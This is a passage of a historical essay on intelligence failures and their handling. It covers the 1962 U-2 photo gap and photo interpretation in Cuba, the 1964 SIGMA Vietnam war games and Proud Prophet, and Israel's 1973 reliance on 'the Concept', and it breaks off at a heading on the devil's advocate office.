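McCone and Kent's office had the same facts but disagreed about what Moscow would gamble for. McCone was right about the missiles but partly wrong about the defences. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, notes that the Soviets meant the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack, and that their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought camouflage would hide the missiles from above.

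Officials had understandable reasons to discount McCone. In August he had proposed staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro, so his warnings sounded like part of a campaign for war. Kent later thought that McCone would have lost the argument even if he had been in Washington, since the intelligence agencies and the government's four leading Soviet specialists were against him. McCone's deputy, General Marshall Carter, passed his cables to the estimators but not to the White House. Discounting McCone's hunch was not in itself neglect, but he was also asking for more reconnaissance flights, which would have settled the question.

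### The gap in the U-2 flights

That spring the CIA had begun sending a U-2 over the length of Cuba about twice a month. On 30 August an American U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, and a few days later another, with a Taiwanese pilot, was lost over China. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked the committee that chose U-2 targets how much intelligence it would lose by photographing Cuba from offshore. He also asked whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. Holland traces these questions to the Bay of Pigs. Critics had blamed Bundy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, for staying passive in 1961 while the CIA and the Pentagon limited the president's options, and neither man wanted that to happen again.

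At a meeting that evening, Rusk argued that losing another plane would cause an uproar abroad and calls for an invasion at home. Carter had hoped for longer flights but accepted four short ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross small parts of the island, away from the SA-2s. The planners launched flights only when they expected less than 25 percent cloud cover, and the hurricane season had begun. In the agency's internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman (1962) found that the four flights took 26 days to complete, with bad weather on 20 of those days.

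| 1962 | U-2 flights | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August, 5 September | Long flights over western and central Cuba find SA-2 sites | No medium-range missiles on the island yet |
| 7–15 September | None | Two ships land equipment for the medium-range missiles |
| About 17 September | One flight, which finds only cloud | First convoys reach San Cristóbal, west of Havana |
| 26 September to 7 October | Four short or offshore flights, none over the missile sites | Crews build the sites |
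| 14 October | One flight over San Cristóbal | Interpreters find the missiles the next day |

Meanwhile refugees and agents were reporting missiles, as they had for years. The CIA's files held 211 such reports from before 1962, all false or mistaken. So from mid-August the agency forbade its analysts to publish anything about missile bases until photographs had confirmed it. The rule was sensible given that record, but it depended on the photographs being taken. Security rules kept the analysts from knowing the flight plans, and Lehman found that they had no way to tell that the photographs would not come soon.

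The ground reports did eventually determine where the planes took photographs. On 21 September CIA analysts received a report of a convoy in Havana carrying long objects under canvas, and on the 27th they received another of a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal. The two matched, and by 3 October the analysts had marked the area as a suspected site for the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile. Even then, a CIA officer asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, to request a flight, because he feared that officials would dismiss anything from the CIA alone.

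On 4 October McCone, back in Washington, showed a White House committee a map of the parts of Cuba that nobody had photographed for a month. Five days later the committee asked an air force colonel for the odds of losing a U-2 over western Cuba, and he said one in six. The committee recommended a single flight, and Kennedy approved it.

A U-2 could not have photographed missile equipment at San Cristóbal before about 17 September, so the gap delayed the discovery by up to four weeks. Raymond Garthoff, a historian who worked on the crisis in the State Department, thought that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would have changed nothing. Holland replies, probably rightly, that finding them a week or ten days later could have changed a great deal, because analysts would have judged that some were ready to fire.

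### Reading the photographs

Major Richard Heyser crossed western Cuba on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington the next morning, where four interpreters examined it. Near San Cristóbal they found long canvas-covered objects on or beside trailers, with trucks and tents around them. They used the plane's height and the camera's focal length to calculate that the objects were more than 60 feet long, far too long to be the SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles they had seen at other sites. They compared the objects with reference pictures, including photographs of missiles in Moscow parades, and only the SS-3 and SS-4 matched. Shortly before four that afternoon, they announced that there were medium-range missiles in Cuba.

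Bundy heard at about ten that night and let Kennedy sleep. The next day Arthur Lundahl, the center's director, showed the president enlarged prints with labels marking each object. Kennedy asked how he knew what they were, and Lundahl said he could tell from their length. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile specialist, explained that the objects, which measured about 67 feet, could be SS-3s, with a range of up to 700 miles, or SS-4s without their nose cones, which could fly 1,100 miles. He did not think they were ready to fire. An untrained viewer could make out almost nothing in the prints. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that he saw only a field that someone might have cleared for a farm or the basement of a house, and that the president later said a site looked like a football field.

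Kennedy therefore had to trust the interpreters, and he had good grounds to. They could explain how they got from the film to their conclusion, and they volunteered their doubt about the range. They also did not confirm reports readily. Between May and October, the center had checked 138 reports from Cuba against its photographs without confirming any offensive missiles. The finding was also awkward for the CIA, which had published the opposite view less than four weeks earlier. Finally, the interpreters found the missiles in the area that the ground reports had singled out.

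Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, provided another check. He had been spying for Britain and the United States since 1961 and had photographed secret manuals, including material on the SS-4. The manuals described how crews laid out and prepared a launch site, so analysts could judge from the reconnaissance photographs how close a site was to firing. They also corroborated what the equipment was, independently of the photo interpreters, but could not show that it was in Cuba. The parade photographs alone might have been enough to identify the missile, and some historians think that popular accounts exaggerate Penkovsky's part. Soviet police arrested him on 22 October.

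Kennedy lifted the limits on U-2 flights on 16 October, and new film soon showed sites for a longer-range missile, the SS-5. The same interpreters, using film from the same kind of camera, could have repeated a mistake, but repeated flights showed construction advancing from day to day, which would not have happened if they had mistaken a farm for a missile site. Jets flying at low level later took pictures that anyone could read. The agencies' joint evaluation, which the State Department has published, expected one SS-5 site to be operational within six weeks and another in the second half of December. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* reported no positive evidence of nuclear warheads on the island.

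Allies also had to decide how far to trust the photographs. On 22 October Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, took prints to Paris, and Sherman Kent went with him to explain them. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, promised his support before looking at them.

### The ExComm

Kennedy gathered about a dozen officials on 16 October to decide what to do. This group, later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, met in secret for six days before he announced the discovery. The secrecy mattered because support for an attack was strongest at the start, when most of the group, including Kennedy, expected to bomb the missile sites. If the news had leaked that first day, he would have had to respond publicly with few other options prepared.

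Over the following days the members considered a diplomatic approach, a limited air strike, a wider one, a blockade and an invasion. At one point they split into groups, wrote out the cases for a strike and a blockade, and exchanged papers for criticism. Kennedy missed several sessions. He kept up his public schedule, including campaign trips to Connecticut and Illinois, to avoid alerting reporters, and his brother thought people spoke more freely without him in the room. On 21 October Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, whether it would destroy every missile, and Sweeney could not promise that it would. Kennedy had already been leaning towards a blockade, and he announced it the next evening, calling it a quarantine.

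This was a much better procedure than the one in 1961. Advisers challenged a favoured plan early, and the president got a direct answer about its weakest point. But the ExComm had limited power over him. On 27 October most members opposed trading American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Kennedy thought the trade reasonable, and that night he sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would be removed. Only a few members knew. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles in return for a public pledge not to invade Cuba and the secret promise about Turkey.

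### What the photographs missed

ExComm members could test a plan against the facts they had, but they all got those facts from the same agencies. In August the CIA told Kennedy that it did not believe there were combat troops among the Soviet arrivals. In mid-September it counted about 4,200 technicians, and in October its figure was still around 10,000. About 42,000 Soviet personnel were actually on the island, including armoured units.

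The intelligence on the warheads had a worse gap. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* reports that Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads for the medium-range missiles were, and that the CIA never gave him a definite answer. Interpreters eventually guessed, wrongly, that they were at a guarded facility near the port of Mariel. The photographs did show a short-range rocket known as the FROG, which could carry a nuclear warhead, but interpreters had no evidence that any of those warheads had arrived. In fact, the Soviets had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, for use against ships and troops.

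The Joint Chiefs had pressed for an air strike followed by an invasion, and on 27 October they formally recommended beginning within two days. American troops would have landed without nuclear weapons of their own, against a force four times the expected size that could have destroyed a beachhead in minutes. Moscow had ordered its commander not to use the warheads without permission, but nobody can say whether local officers would have obeyed under attack. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned about the warheads from a Soviet general at a conference in Havana in 1992. The evaluators had accurately reported that they had no positive evidence of warheads, but a planner could easily have taken this to mean that there were none.

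### Kent's defence

Four post-mortems examined the CIA's performance, and Kent answered his critics in 1964 in the agency's classified journal. He admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion but denied that it had reasoned badly. The inspector general had picked out eight reports that pointed to offensive missiles, from more than a thousand received over six months. Kent thought two or three deserved attention, and none had reached Washington by 19 September. He also argued against listing every possibility, because it helps nobody plan, and against assuming the worst, because it teaches readers to ignore warnings. He thought the real error was in Moscow. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote. He added that the United States had reacted as angrily as his office had expected.

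Kent was right about the evidence on the missiles themselves, but the estimators underused other evidence. Lehman, who called their judgement of Soviet risk-taking "gravely in error", noted that the build-up was much faster than Soviet arms programmes elsewhere and that Soviet crews were probably manning the new equipment. He also had a more recent precedent than Kent's. That August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Moscow had just risked fighting an American ally over an interest that was not vital to the Soviet Union.

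*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) focuses on the assumption that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Cuba, which nobody in Kent's office seems to have questioned. If the estimators had written it down as an assumption, a reader could have asked what would follow if it was false. Kent's office was half right about the motive. Khrushchev did fear an American invasion, and he expected missiles, once operational, to prevent one. Kent conceded that his office never took the step from seeing anti-aircraft missiles as a deterrent to seeing nuclear missiles as a stronger one. That is harder to excuse than failing to foresee an irrational act, because the step follows from the estimate's own first conclusion.

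It is also debatable how badly Khrushchev miscalculated. He had to back down in public, and his colleagues held it against him when they removed him in 1964. But he secured the pledge not to invade and the removal of the Jupiters. The second concession stayed secret for nearly three decades, and Kent's article shows no sign that he knew about it. Kent's defence depends on the gamble having been plainly foolish, and the full terms make it look less foolish.

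CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind. Its practical effect was smaller than that suggests. Rusk and Bundy had cut back the flights nine days before the agencies approved it, and Lehman found no case of anyone citing it to oppose a later flight. The CIA's own analysts also doubted its judgment that a missile base would be out of keeping with Soviet policy, and two weeks after its approval they asked for photographs of San Cristóbal.

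## The SIGMA war games on Vietnam, 1964

Most of Kennedy's senior advisers stayed on to serve Lyndon Johnson after the assassination in November 1963. Some of them had concluded from the Cuban crisis that a measured use of force could signal resolve and make an opponent back down. In February 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, applied this idea to Vietnam, where the communist North was supporting the Viet Cong, guerrillas who were fighting the American-backed government of the South. Rostow argued that the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, would call off the guerrillas to protect his country's new factories if the United States credibly threatened to bomb them. This idea grew into a strategy known as graduated pressure, in which the United States would begin with limited bombing and leave the government in Hanoi to worry about what might follow.

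Whether bombing would work depended on how Hanoi would react, which U-2 photographs could not show. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led a small group of intelligence officers who studied Rostow's plan for about two weeks. They concluded that bombing would probably fail, because Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then had officials act out the war in two games, SIGMA I-64 in April and SIGMA II-64 in September. In both, the bombing failed to stop Hanoi. Less than six months after the second game, President Johnson ordered much the same bombing campaign.

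### How the games worked

The Joint War Games Agency, a branch of the Joint Chiefs' organisation, ran ten SIGMA games on South-East Asia between 1962 and 1967. Each took almost a thousand hours of work to design and run, according to Schneider and Ganz's *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (2024). Ganz describes the procedure in *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion. Following the usual pattern, the teams sent messages listing their military and political actions, and a control group of experts ruled on each move and updated the scenario. At the end, everyone met to argue about what had happened.

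The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers a two-move game played from 6 to 9 April 1964 by three teams of about fifteen people. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. The agency used free adjudication, meaning that a control group of experts relied on its own judgement rather than fixed rules to decide, for example, how much North Vietnam suffered when Blue bombed a railway.

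The April players were mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (1964), Bundy accepted the invitation and put one of his staff, Michael Forrestal, on the Yellow team. Higher-ranking officials came on the last day to criticise. In September the senior officials played, including Bundy, who was still national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs; General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff; and Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defence. There were only two teams this time, and accounts disagree about who sat where. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reported that Robert Johnson remembered Wheeler leading the Hanoi team, while others put Wheeler on the American side.

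### What happened in play

In SIGMA I, the Blue team, which included some firm believers in air power, bombed the North to signal American resolve. Red responded by sending large numbers of regular North Vietnamese soldiers into the Central Highlands of South Vietnam, which led Blue to commit American troops. The control group also created political trouble for Blue. In one scenario, dated 22 July 1964, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and addressed the United Nations in fluent English, holding up photographs, some of them faked, of dead women and children.

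Harold Ford, a CIA estimator who played in the game, describes its ending in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. North Vietnam had been heavily bombed but was still increasing its pressure on the South. Blue's remaining choices were to expand the war against the North and risk bringing in China, or to begin withdrawing and lose credibility. The game's analysts thought air power could do little to the Viet Cong, who needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day. The final report also warned that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public, and that it would be hard to prove how far outside communists were responsible for the war.

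In its most quoted sentence, the game's director wrote that the North could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" and keep up the war. He was referring only to what South Vietnam could then inflict by air and commando raids, not to the full strength of the American air force.

SIGMA II tested the same idea with more senior players. By 15 April 1965 in the game, American aircraft had been bombing the North, and the control group reported that it had constantly looked for signs that Hanoi was halting its offensive and found none. Viet Cong attacks had increased immediately, and the communists in Laos had resumed fighting. The player acting as president had already sent a Marine force to South Vietnam. The game ended in stalemate. Robert Myers, a CIA officer who took part, wrote afterwards that even five American divisions would not materially change the situation. He saw "a grave question"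 about how the United States was supposed to win if bombing would not work and it was reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

Operation Rolling Thunder, the real bombing campaign, began on 2 March 1965 and continued until the autumn of 1968.

| | In the games | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| American bombing campaign begins | Early spring 1965 | 2 March 1965 |
| Marines land | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
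| Hanoi's response | Sends more regular troops south | Sends its first full division south in late 1964, and many more troops in 1965 |
| American troops | Up to five divisions (Myers), or 500,000 men (McMaster) | More than 500,000 by 1968 |
| Effect of the bombing | Hanoi does not yield | Hanoi does not yield |

The match is impressive, though some of it is easy to explain. By 7 September 1964 Johnson's advisers had agreed that air attacks were inevitable and would probably begin early in the new year. The men who played SIGMA II soon afterwards were largely acting out their own plans, so it isn't surprising that they got the dates nearly right. The figure of 500,000 comes from an essay by H. R. McMaster, a historian and retired general, which *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes at length. His account, in which the game ended after five years of fighting, is hard to reconcile with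 Ganz's remark that the games usually covered two to four months, or with Myers's five divisions.

The players were right that Hanoi would match American escalation. But Mark Moyar, another historian on the Hoover panel, says that North Vietnam sent its first full division south soon after Johnson's election victory in November 1964, months before Rolling Thunder. The bombing therefore did not cause all of the escalation that followed. Clodfelter found in *Air Power and Limited War* that the campaign contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, non-communist South Vietnam.

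### Why the results carried little weight

Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Johnson. Kempster reported that the president had "probably" read them, but his source was Robert Johnson, who was repeating assurances from others. It is well documented, however, that officials often left out doubts about bombing when they advised their superiors. Rostow briefed Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, on the bombing plan before Robert Johnson's group had finished its work, and no surviving file shows that he told Rusk the group had rejected it. In November a committee drew up bombing options, and its intelligence panel judged that none was likely to make Hanoi give way. Rusk, McNamara and the committee's chairman, William Bundy (McGeorge's brother), met the president on 19 November and did not mention the panel's judgement.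 Two days later the committee sent up its final report without a note of dissent.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the only senior official who used the games in an argument. A few weeks after SIGMA I, he asked Rusk why they were considering air attacks when a war game had just shown such attacks to be ineffective. He apparently got no answer. In October he wrote a 67-page critique of the whole policy. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records William Bundy's recollection that the president had asked for the paper at a meeting on 3 October, but neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows such a meeting. Ball had studied the limited effects of the Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War, so the game probably supported doubts he already had.

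Schneider and Ganz also credit the games with reducing CIA director John McCone's faith in strategic bombing, but the record makes this doubtful. On 18 May 1964, six weeks after SIGMA I, McCone joined McNamara in telling Johnson that South Vietnam might be lost without action against the North. A week later he was urging that any attack be forceful. A former aide recalled that McCone hated all war games and went to one session of SIGMA II because the other senior officials would be there.

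The missing path to the president can't be the whole explanation, because McGeorge Bundy had played in SIGMA II and advised Johnson directly. He found its conclusion "too harsh". LeMay came on the last day of the April game to criticise it, furiously charged that someone had rigged it, and complained that it gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought the games paid too much attention to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. LeMay was partly right, since under free adjudication the control group decided the results of air strikes by its own judgment. But Ford and a CIA colleague complained to McCone that the April game was unrealistic in the other direction. They thought too many players had assumed that attacks on the North would cripple the Viet Cong, whose main sources of strength were in the South, and that the play had badly underestimated opposition from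 Congress, the public and other countries. As far as Ford knew, nobody responded.

The intelligence agencies did not treat the games as settling the matter either. A joint estimate of 9 October 1964, written after both games, judged that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its military attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, arguing that Hanoi was more likely to step up its attacks. The bureau was proved right on 1 November, when a Viet Cong raid on Bien Hoa airfield, near Saigon, destroyed five American bombers.

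By then the policy was hard to change. In March the president had approved a directive that made the domino theory official policy. Nobody asked the CIA about the theory until about ten weeks later, and its sceptical reply changed nothing. Robert Johnson later said that officials felt they had no alternative, and he admitted that his group had not been able to suggest one. By the follow-up game in 1965, there was little room left to change course. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes three moves played from 26 to 30 July. On 28 July, during the game, President Johnson announced that he was sending more troops. The agency had planned a discussion of a few hours with senior officials, but they cut it to thirty minutes. The game's director spent three paragraphs complaining about this.

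McMaster puts most of the blame on the president. He argues that Johnson saw Vietnam mainly as a danger to his election in 1964 and then to the Great Society, his programme of social legislation. Johnson wanted a middle course that would spare him a public choice between war and withdrawal, and his advisers supplied one. In McMaster's account, the games had no effect because they cast doubt on that course. William Bundy later described the planning of that spring as "an emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Schneider suspects that the games served the same purpose by keeping the Joint Chiefs busy. That would explain why the Pentagon kept playing them, but it is a hypothesis, and she has no document that states such a motive.

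Moyar agrees about the election but thinks Johnson understood the war better than this suggests. He argues that Johnson expected a long and bloody fight but believed that leaving would be worse because other Asian countries would fall. Johnson's cable to his ambassador in Saigon on 30 December 1964 supports this view, saying "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air" and adding that he was ready to send more ground troops. So he already accepted much of what the games had shown about bombing, but he still ordered Rolling Thunder two months later. Getting the reports to Johnson by a better route would have changed little about that decision. It might have mattered more for the ground war, since the games had also ended in stalemate after the players sent troops.

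### What one game can show

Even officials who wanted to learn from the games had good reason not to treat them as forecasts. Schneider told the Hoover panel that the players "hunched in the correct direction" about Hanoi's will and about public opinion, but that a hundred or two hundred more plays might have ended very differently. If a single play passes through ten turning points and has an 80 percent chance of matching reality at each, it has only about an 11 percent chance of matching the whole sequence. The Pentagon's gamers knew about this problem, and their *Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962* has a section on the limits of gaming.

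The choice of players also limits what a result can prove. Suppose an official thought bombing had an even chance of failing, and the players and umpires were so sceptical that the game would end in failure 90 percent of the time if bombing was hopeless and 60 percent of the time if it would have worked. One failed game should then raise the official's estimate of failure only from 50 percent to 60. These figures are invented, but CIA officers did sit on all three teams in SIGMA I, and their agency had doubted the bombing plan beforehand. Schneider and Ganz emphasise that the results stayed the same across changes of scenario, rules and players. That is better evidence than any one game, but the ten games are not independent confirmations because they drew on the same few offices.

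War games also provide no evidence about options that nobody plays. Moyar objects that the SIGMA players mostly tried graduated pressure and hardly tested heavy bombing or an invasion of the North. He points out that Hanoi agreed to a peace after intense bombing in 1972. His objection to the games is fair, but the 1972 bombing is weak evidence of what bombing would have achieved in 1965. By 1972 North Vietnam was fighting with large conventional forces that needed fuel and ammunition, and the United States was asking for much less. The intelligence panel of November 1964 had pointed out that most North Vietnamese lived in villages that largely supported themselves, so wrecking the factories would not have much effect on their daily lives.

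SIGMA could legitimately show that graduated pressure depended on an assumption about Hanoi, and that knowledgeable people asked to think like Hanoi did not behave as the assumption required. A Red player explained after the 1962 game that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to be trying not to lose. The games also showed that Blue had no good next move once the first bombs failed. Officials could have used either finding, without a probability estimate, to question the planners the next morning, for example by asking what the United States would do if Hanoi sent more troops. The games could not help Johnson judge whether South Vietnam was worth fighting for, and most were built on the assumption that its loss would bring down its neighbours.

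### Proud Prophet and nuclear restraint

Proud Prophet, a June 1983 exercise in which American officials played out a war with the Soviet Union, is supposed to have had the influence that SIGMA lacked. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the Yale professor Paul Bracken writes that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly took part, and that the players used actual war plans. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose theory of threats and signals had influenced the advocates of graduated pressure, designed the game.

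The American side tried several ideas then current in Washington, including limited nuclear strikes meant to shock Moscow into a ceasefire. The Soviet team took the strikes as an attack on its country and replied with a much larger one. The exchange grew until the control group counted about half a billion dead. Bracken writes that the result shocked those involved and that the administration then stopped talking about limited nuclear war and dropped some of its riskier ideas.

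Proud Prophet is well documented, but there is little evidence of its influence. Later accounts rely heavily on Bracken, and the Pentagon withheld large parts of its report on the game when it released it. Other explanations also fit the timing. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and American plans still included options for limited strikes after 1983. Weinberger was present, so nobody had to report the result to him, but Bundy had also been in the room in 1964 and his presence made no difference. Perhaps Proud Prophet was easier to accept because its result agreed with the president's existing views.

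The political scientist Reid Pauly has found a better use for such records. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), he examined 26 political-military games that American officials played during the Cold War, looking at whether the players used nuclear weapons and the reasons they gave. They were reluctant to use them, even against enemies who had none. Pauly treats the games as evidence about the players, much as one might study AI models' moves in a war game to learn about the models, and does not ask whether the scenarios came true. Twenty-six games are also a far sounder basis than one. Players know the war is not real, so they may be bolder than a president would be, which would make their restraint stronger evidence. But they also know that their colleagues and superiors are watching, and some may have behaved as they thought a responsible official should. Pauly's evidence is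 mostly about the decision to use the first nuclear weapon, whereas the players in Proud Prophet had already taken that step and could not find a way to stop.

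## Israel's intelligence monopoly in 1973 and the devil's advocate created after it

In 1973 one agency, the army's Directorate of Military Intelligence (Aman), wrote Israel's national estimate of whether neighbouring states would attack. Ministers had no second opinion of the kind American leaders had in 1964, when the State Department's intelligence bureau could record its dissent in the joint estimate of whether bombing would stop North Vietnam. In the first days of October, Aman's chief, Major General Eli Zeira, judged the probability of an attack low. On the afternoon of 6 October, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had occupied since 1967. Israel had regained the initiative by the ceasefire, less than three weeks later, but about 2,600 of its soldiers had died.

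### The Concept

Aman's estimate rested on two assumptions that Israelis later called "the Concept". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons to offset Israel's air force, above all long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. The second was that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt had few of these weapons, so Aman expected no attack for several years. The reasoning was valid, in that if both assumptions were true, even a large Syrian build-up could not mean war, because Syria would wait for Egypt, which was still waiting for Moscow to send the weapons.

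The proposition about Egypt had an excellent source. Ashraf Marwan was the son-in-law of Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's former president, and an aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. In 1970 he offered his services to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to the CIA's *The Angel*, a review of Uri Bar-Joseph's book about him, Marwan gave the Israelis Egyptian plans showing that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai without first neutralising Israel's air superiority. This was true when he reported it. But in October 1972 Sadat told his generals to prepare a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the canal and hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles to force Israel to negotiate. Marwan reported this change accurately too, but Aman kept believing the earlier version.

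The plans had come from the top of the Egyptian government, and few people were allowed to know who had supplied them, so an outsider who doubted the Concept could not argue about its source. Aman also assumed that Egypt would fight only a war it could win (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*), so a limited attack looked pointless and a report of one looked mistaken. Above all, Aman expected the bombers and missiles to arrive before a war, but Sadat had decided he no longer needed them, and no inventory of Egyptian weapons could have revealed that.

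Some Israelis also believed Marwan less because he had warned of war a couple of times when Egypt seemed about to attack and no attack came, the historian Abraham Rabinovich told The Jewish Press (2014). When Egypt massed troops in the spring of 1973, Lieutenant General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took expensive precautions, while Zeira predicted that there would be no war. Zeira was right, which gave him a good deal of authority that autumn. It should have given him much less, because anyone who had predicted "no war" every month since the ceasefire of 1970 would have been right every time until then.

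Some Israelis believe that Marwan was working for Egypt all along. ICGS, an Israeli research institute, has published the argument that he planted the Concept as part of Sadat's deception, and Zeira held a similar view. Middle East Eye's *Israel* quotes the reply of David Barnea, a later head of the Mossad, that a joint army and Mossad team had checked such claims intensively before the war and that the agencies checked them again afterwards. Both sides have reputations to protect. The deception theory does not easily explain why an Egyptian agent would tell Israel that Sadat had dropped his conditions, or warn it the night before the attack. But Aman would have been wrong in either case, because it judged Egypt's intentions in October 1973 from a report from an earlier year.

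### What Golda Meir heard

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan came secretly to Israel to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir, that war was coming. The Brookings Institution's *Enigma* reports that Jordan's intelligence service had recruited a Syrian major general, who supplied details of Syria's war plan and its cooperation with Egypt. It adds that Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, had asked Hussein directly whether he would join an attack. Neither Hussein nor the general depended on Marwan, so the warning was independent corroboration of the danger. The army sent more tanks to the Golan, but Aman treated the warning as one about Syria, which according to the Concept would not fight alone.

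During the following week Egypt massed troops along the canal for what it described as an exercise. Aman accepted this explanation, partly because the build-up resembled the one in the spring. It attributed the Syrian troop concentrations to fear of Israel, whose pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September. Each explanation was plausible, but Aman's assessment depended on both being true. If each had independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of both being true would have been only 64 percent.

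Some officers were unconvinced. On 1 and 3 October Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real crossing, but his superior did not pass the papers on. In the north, a commander received a warning that Syria would attack on 2 October, but nobody could confirm it. Soldiers in the south had a secret list of 14 signs that should precede an Egyptian attack. None of the signs appeared, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*. Such a list could easily reassure the people who relied on it.

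When Meir returned from Europe on 3 October, Zeira's deputy told her that war was unlikely. The next day the Soviet Union began flying thousands of its officers and their families out of Egypt and Syria, and Zeira could not explain why. According to The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War*, Meir said at a series of emergency meetings on 5 October that she was alarmed, but Zeira did not change his view. The ministers compromised by putting the regular army on its highest alert without calling up the reserves, who made up 80 percent of the ground forces. They expected a clear warning before any attack.

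Their confidence depended partly on a secret source. Israel had planted listening devices on communication lines inside Egypt, to be used when war threatened. According to Bar-Joseph, a former Aman analyst who became a political scientist, Zeira's subordinates asked him to switch the devices on, but he refused to do more than test them briefly because he feared that the Egyptians would find them. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked him about the devices and came away believing that they were working and had picked up nothing alarming. The lack of alarming intercepts would have been good evidence that no attack was coming if the devices had been on, but only Zeira's staff knew that they were off.

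Aman's written survey of 5 October described the Egyptian deployment in great detail and acknowledged that it looked like preparation for an attack. It then concluded that Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, so the probability of war was low. A reader could have found the evidence against this conclusion in the preceding pages. But the survey gave no number for "low" and did not show how much that judgment depended on the Concept.

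That night Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The message reached Israel before dawn. In the morning Elazar asked Meir for a full mobilisation, while Dayan wanted to call up far fewer men. Meir, who had no military training, had to choose between them and mostly sided with Elazar. She refused his request for a pre-emptive air strike because she feared losing American support. Marwan had said the attack would come at sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon. Israel's war plans assumed at least 48 hours' warning to call up the reserves, but it had only a few hours.

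### The Agranat Commission and the monopoly

In November 1973 Meir's government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. It reported the following April that Aman had had ample information to warn of the attack but had explained it away because it contradicted the Concept. It also criticised Zeira for promising the army, without good grounds, enough warning to mobilise. On the commission's recommendation, Zeira and Elazar lost their posts. The commission largely cleared Meir and Dayan, which outraged many Israelis, and Meir resigned within days.

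The commissioners were right to look beyond Zeira to how Israel produced its intelligence estimates. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* says that for about two decades after 1948 the foreign ministers, Meir among them, led the assessment of political developments, and that branches of government often interpreted the same information differently. By 1973 the army's intelligence branch, Aman, dominated this work. The Mossad ran Marwan and passed on his reports, but it had no research department that could challenge Aman's interpretation. Ministers could read some of the raw material. If they doubted the estimate, though, they had only their own judgement to set against that of the professionals. Meir later wrote that she should have trusted her instinct and mobilised.

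American analysts also thought war unlikely, but they gave heavy weight to the Israelis' view, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The intelligence monopoly does not fully explain the failure. A second agency might have agreed with the first, and ministers found the Concept convenient. If Egypt could not fight, Israel had little reason to make concessions over Sinai. Bruce Riedel, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by Hanauer and Connell, points out that political leaders believed deeply in the Concept as a matter of policy as well as intelligence. Meir Amit, who had run the Mossad in the 1960s, warned soon after the war against making intelligence the scapegoat for a failure everyone had shared.

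### The devil's advocate office

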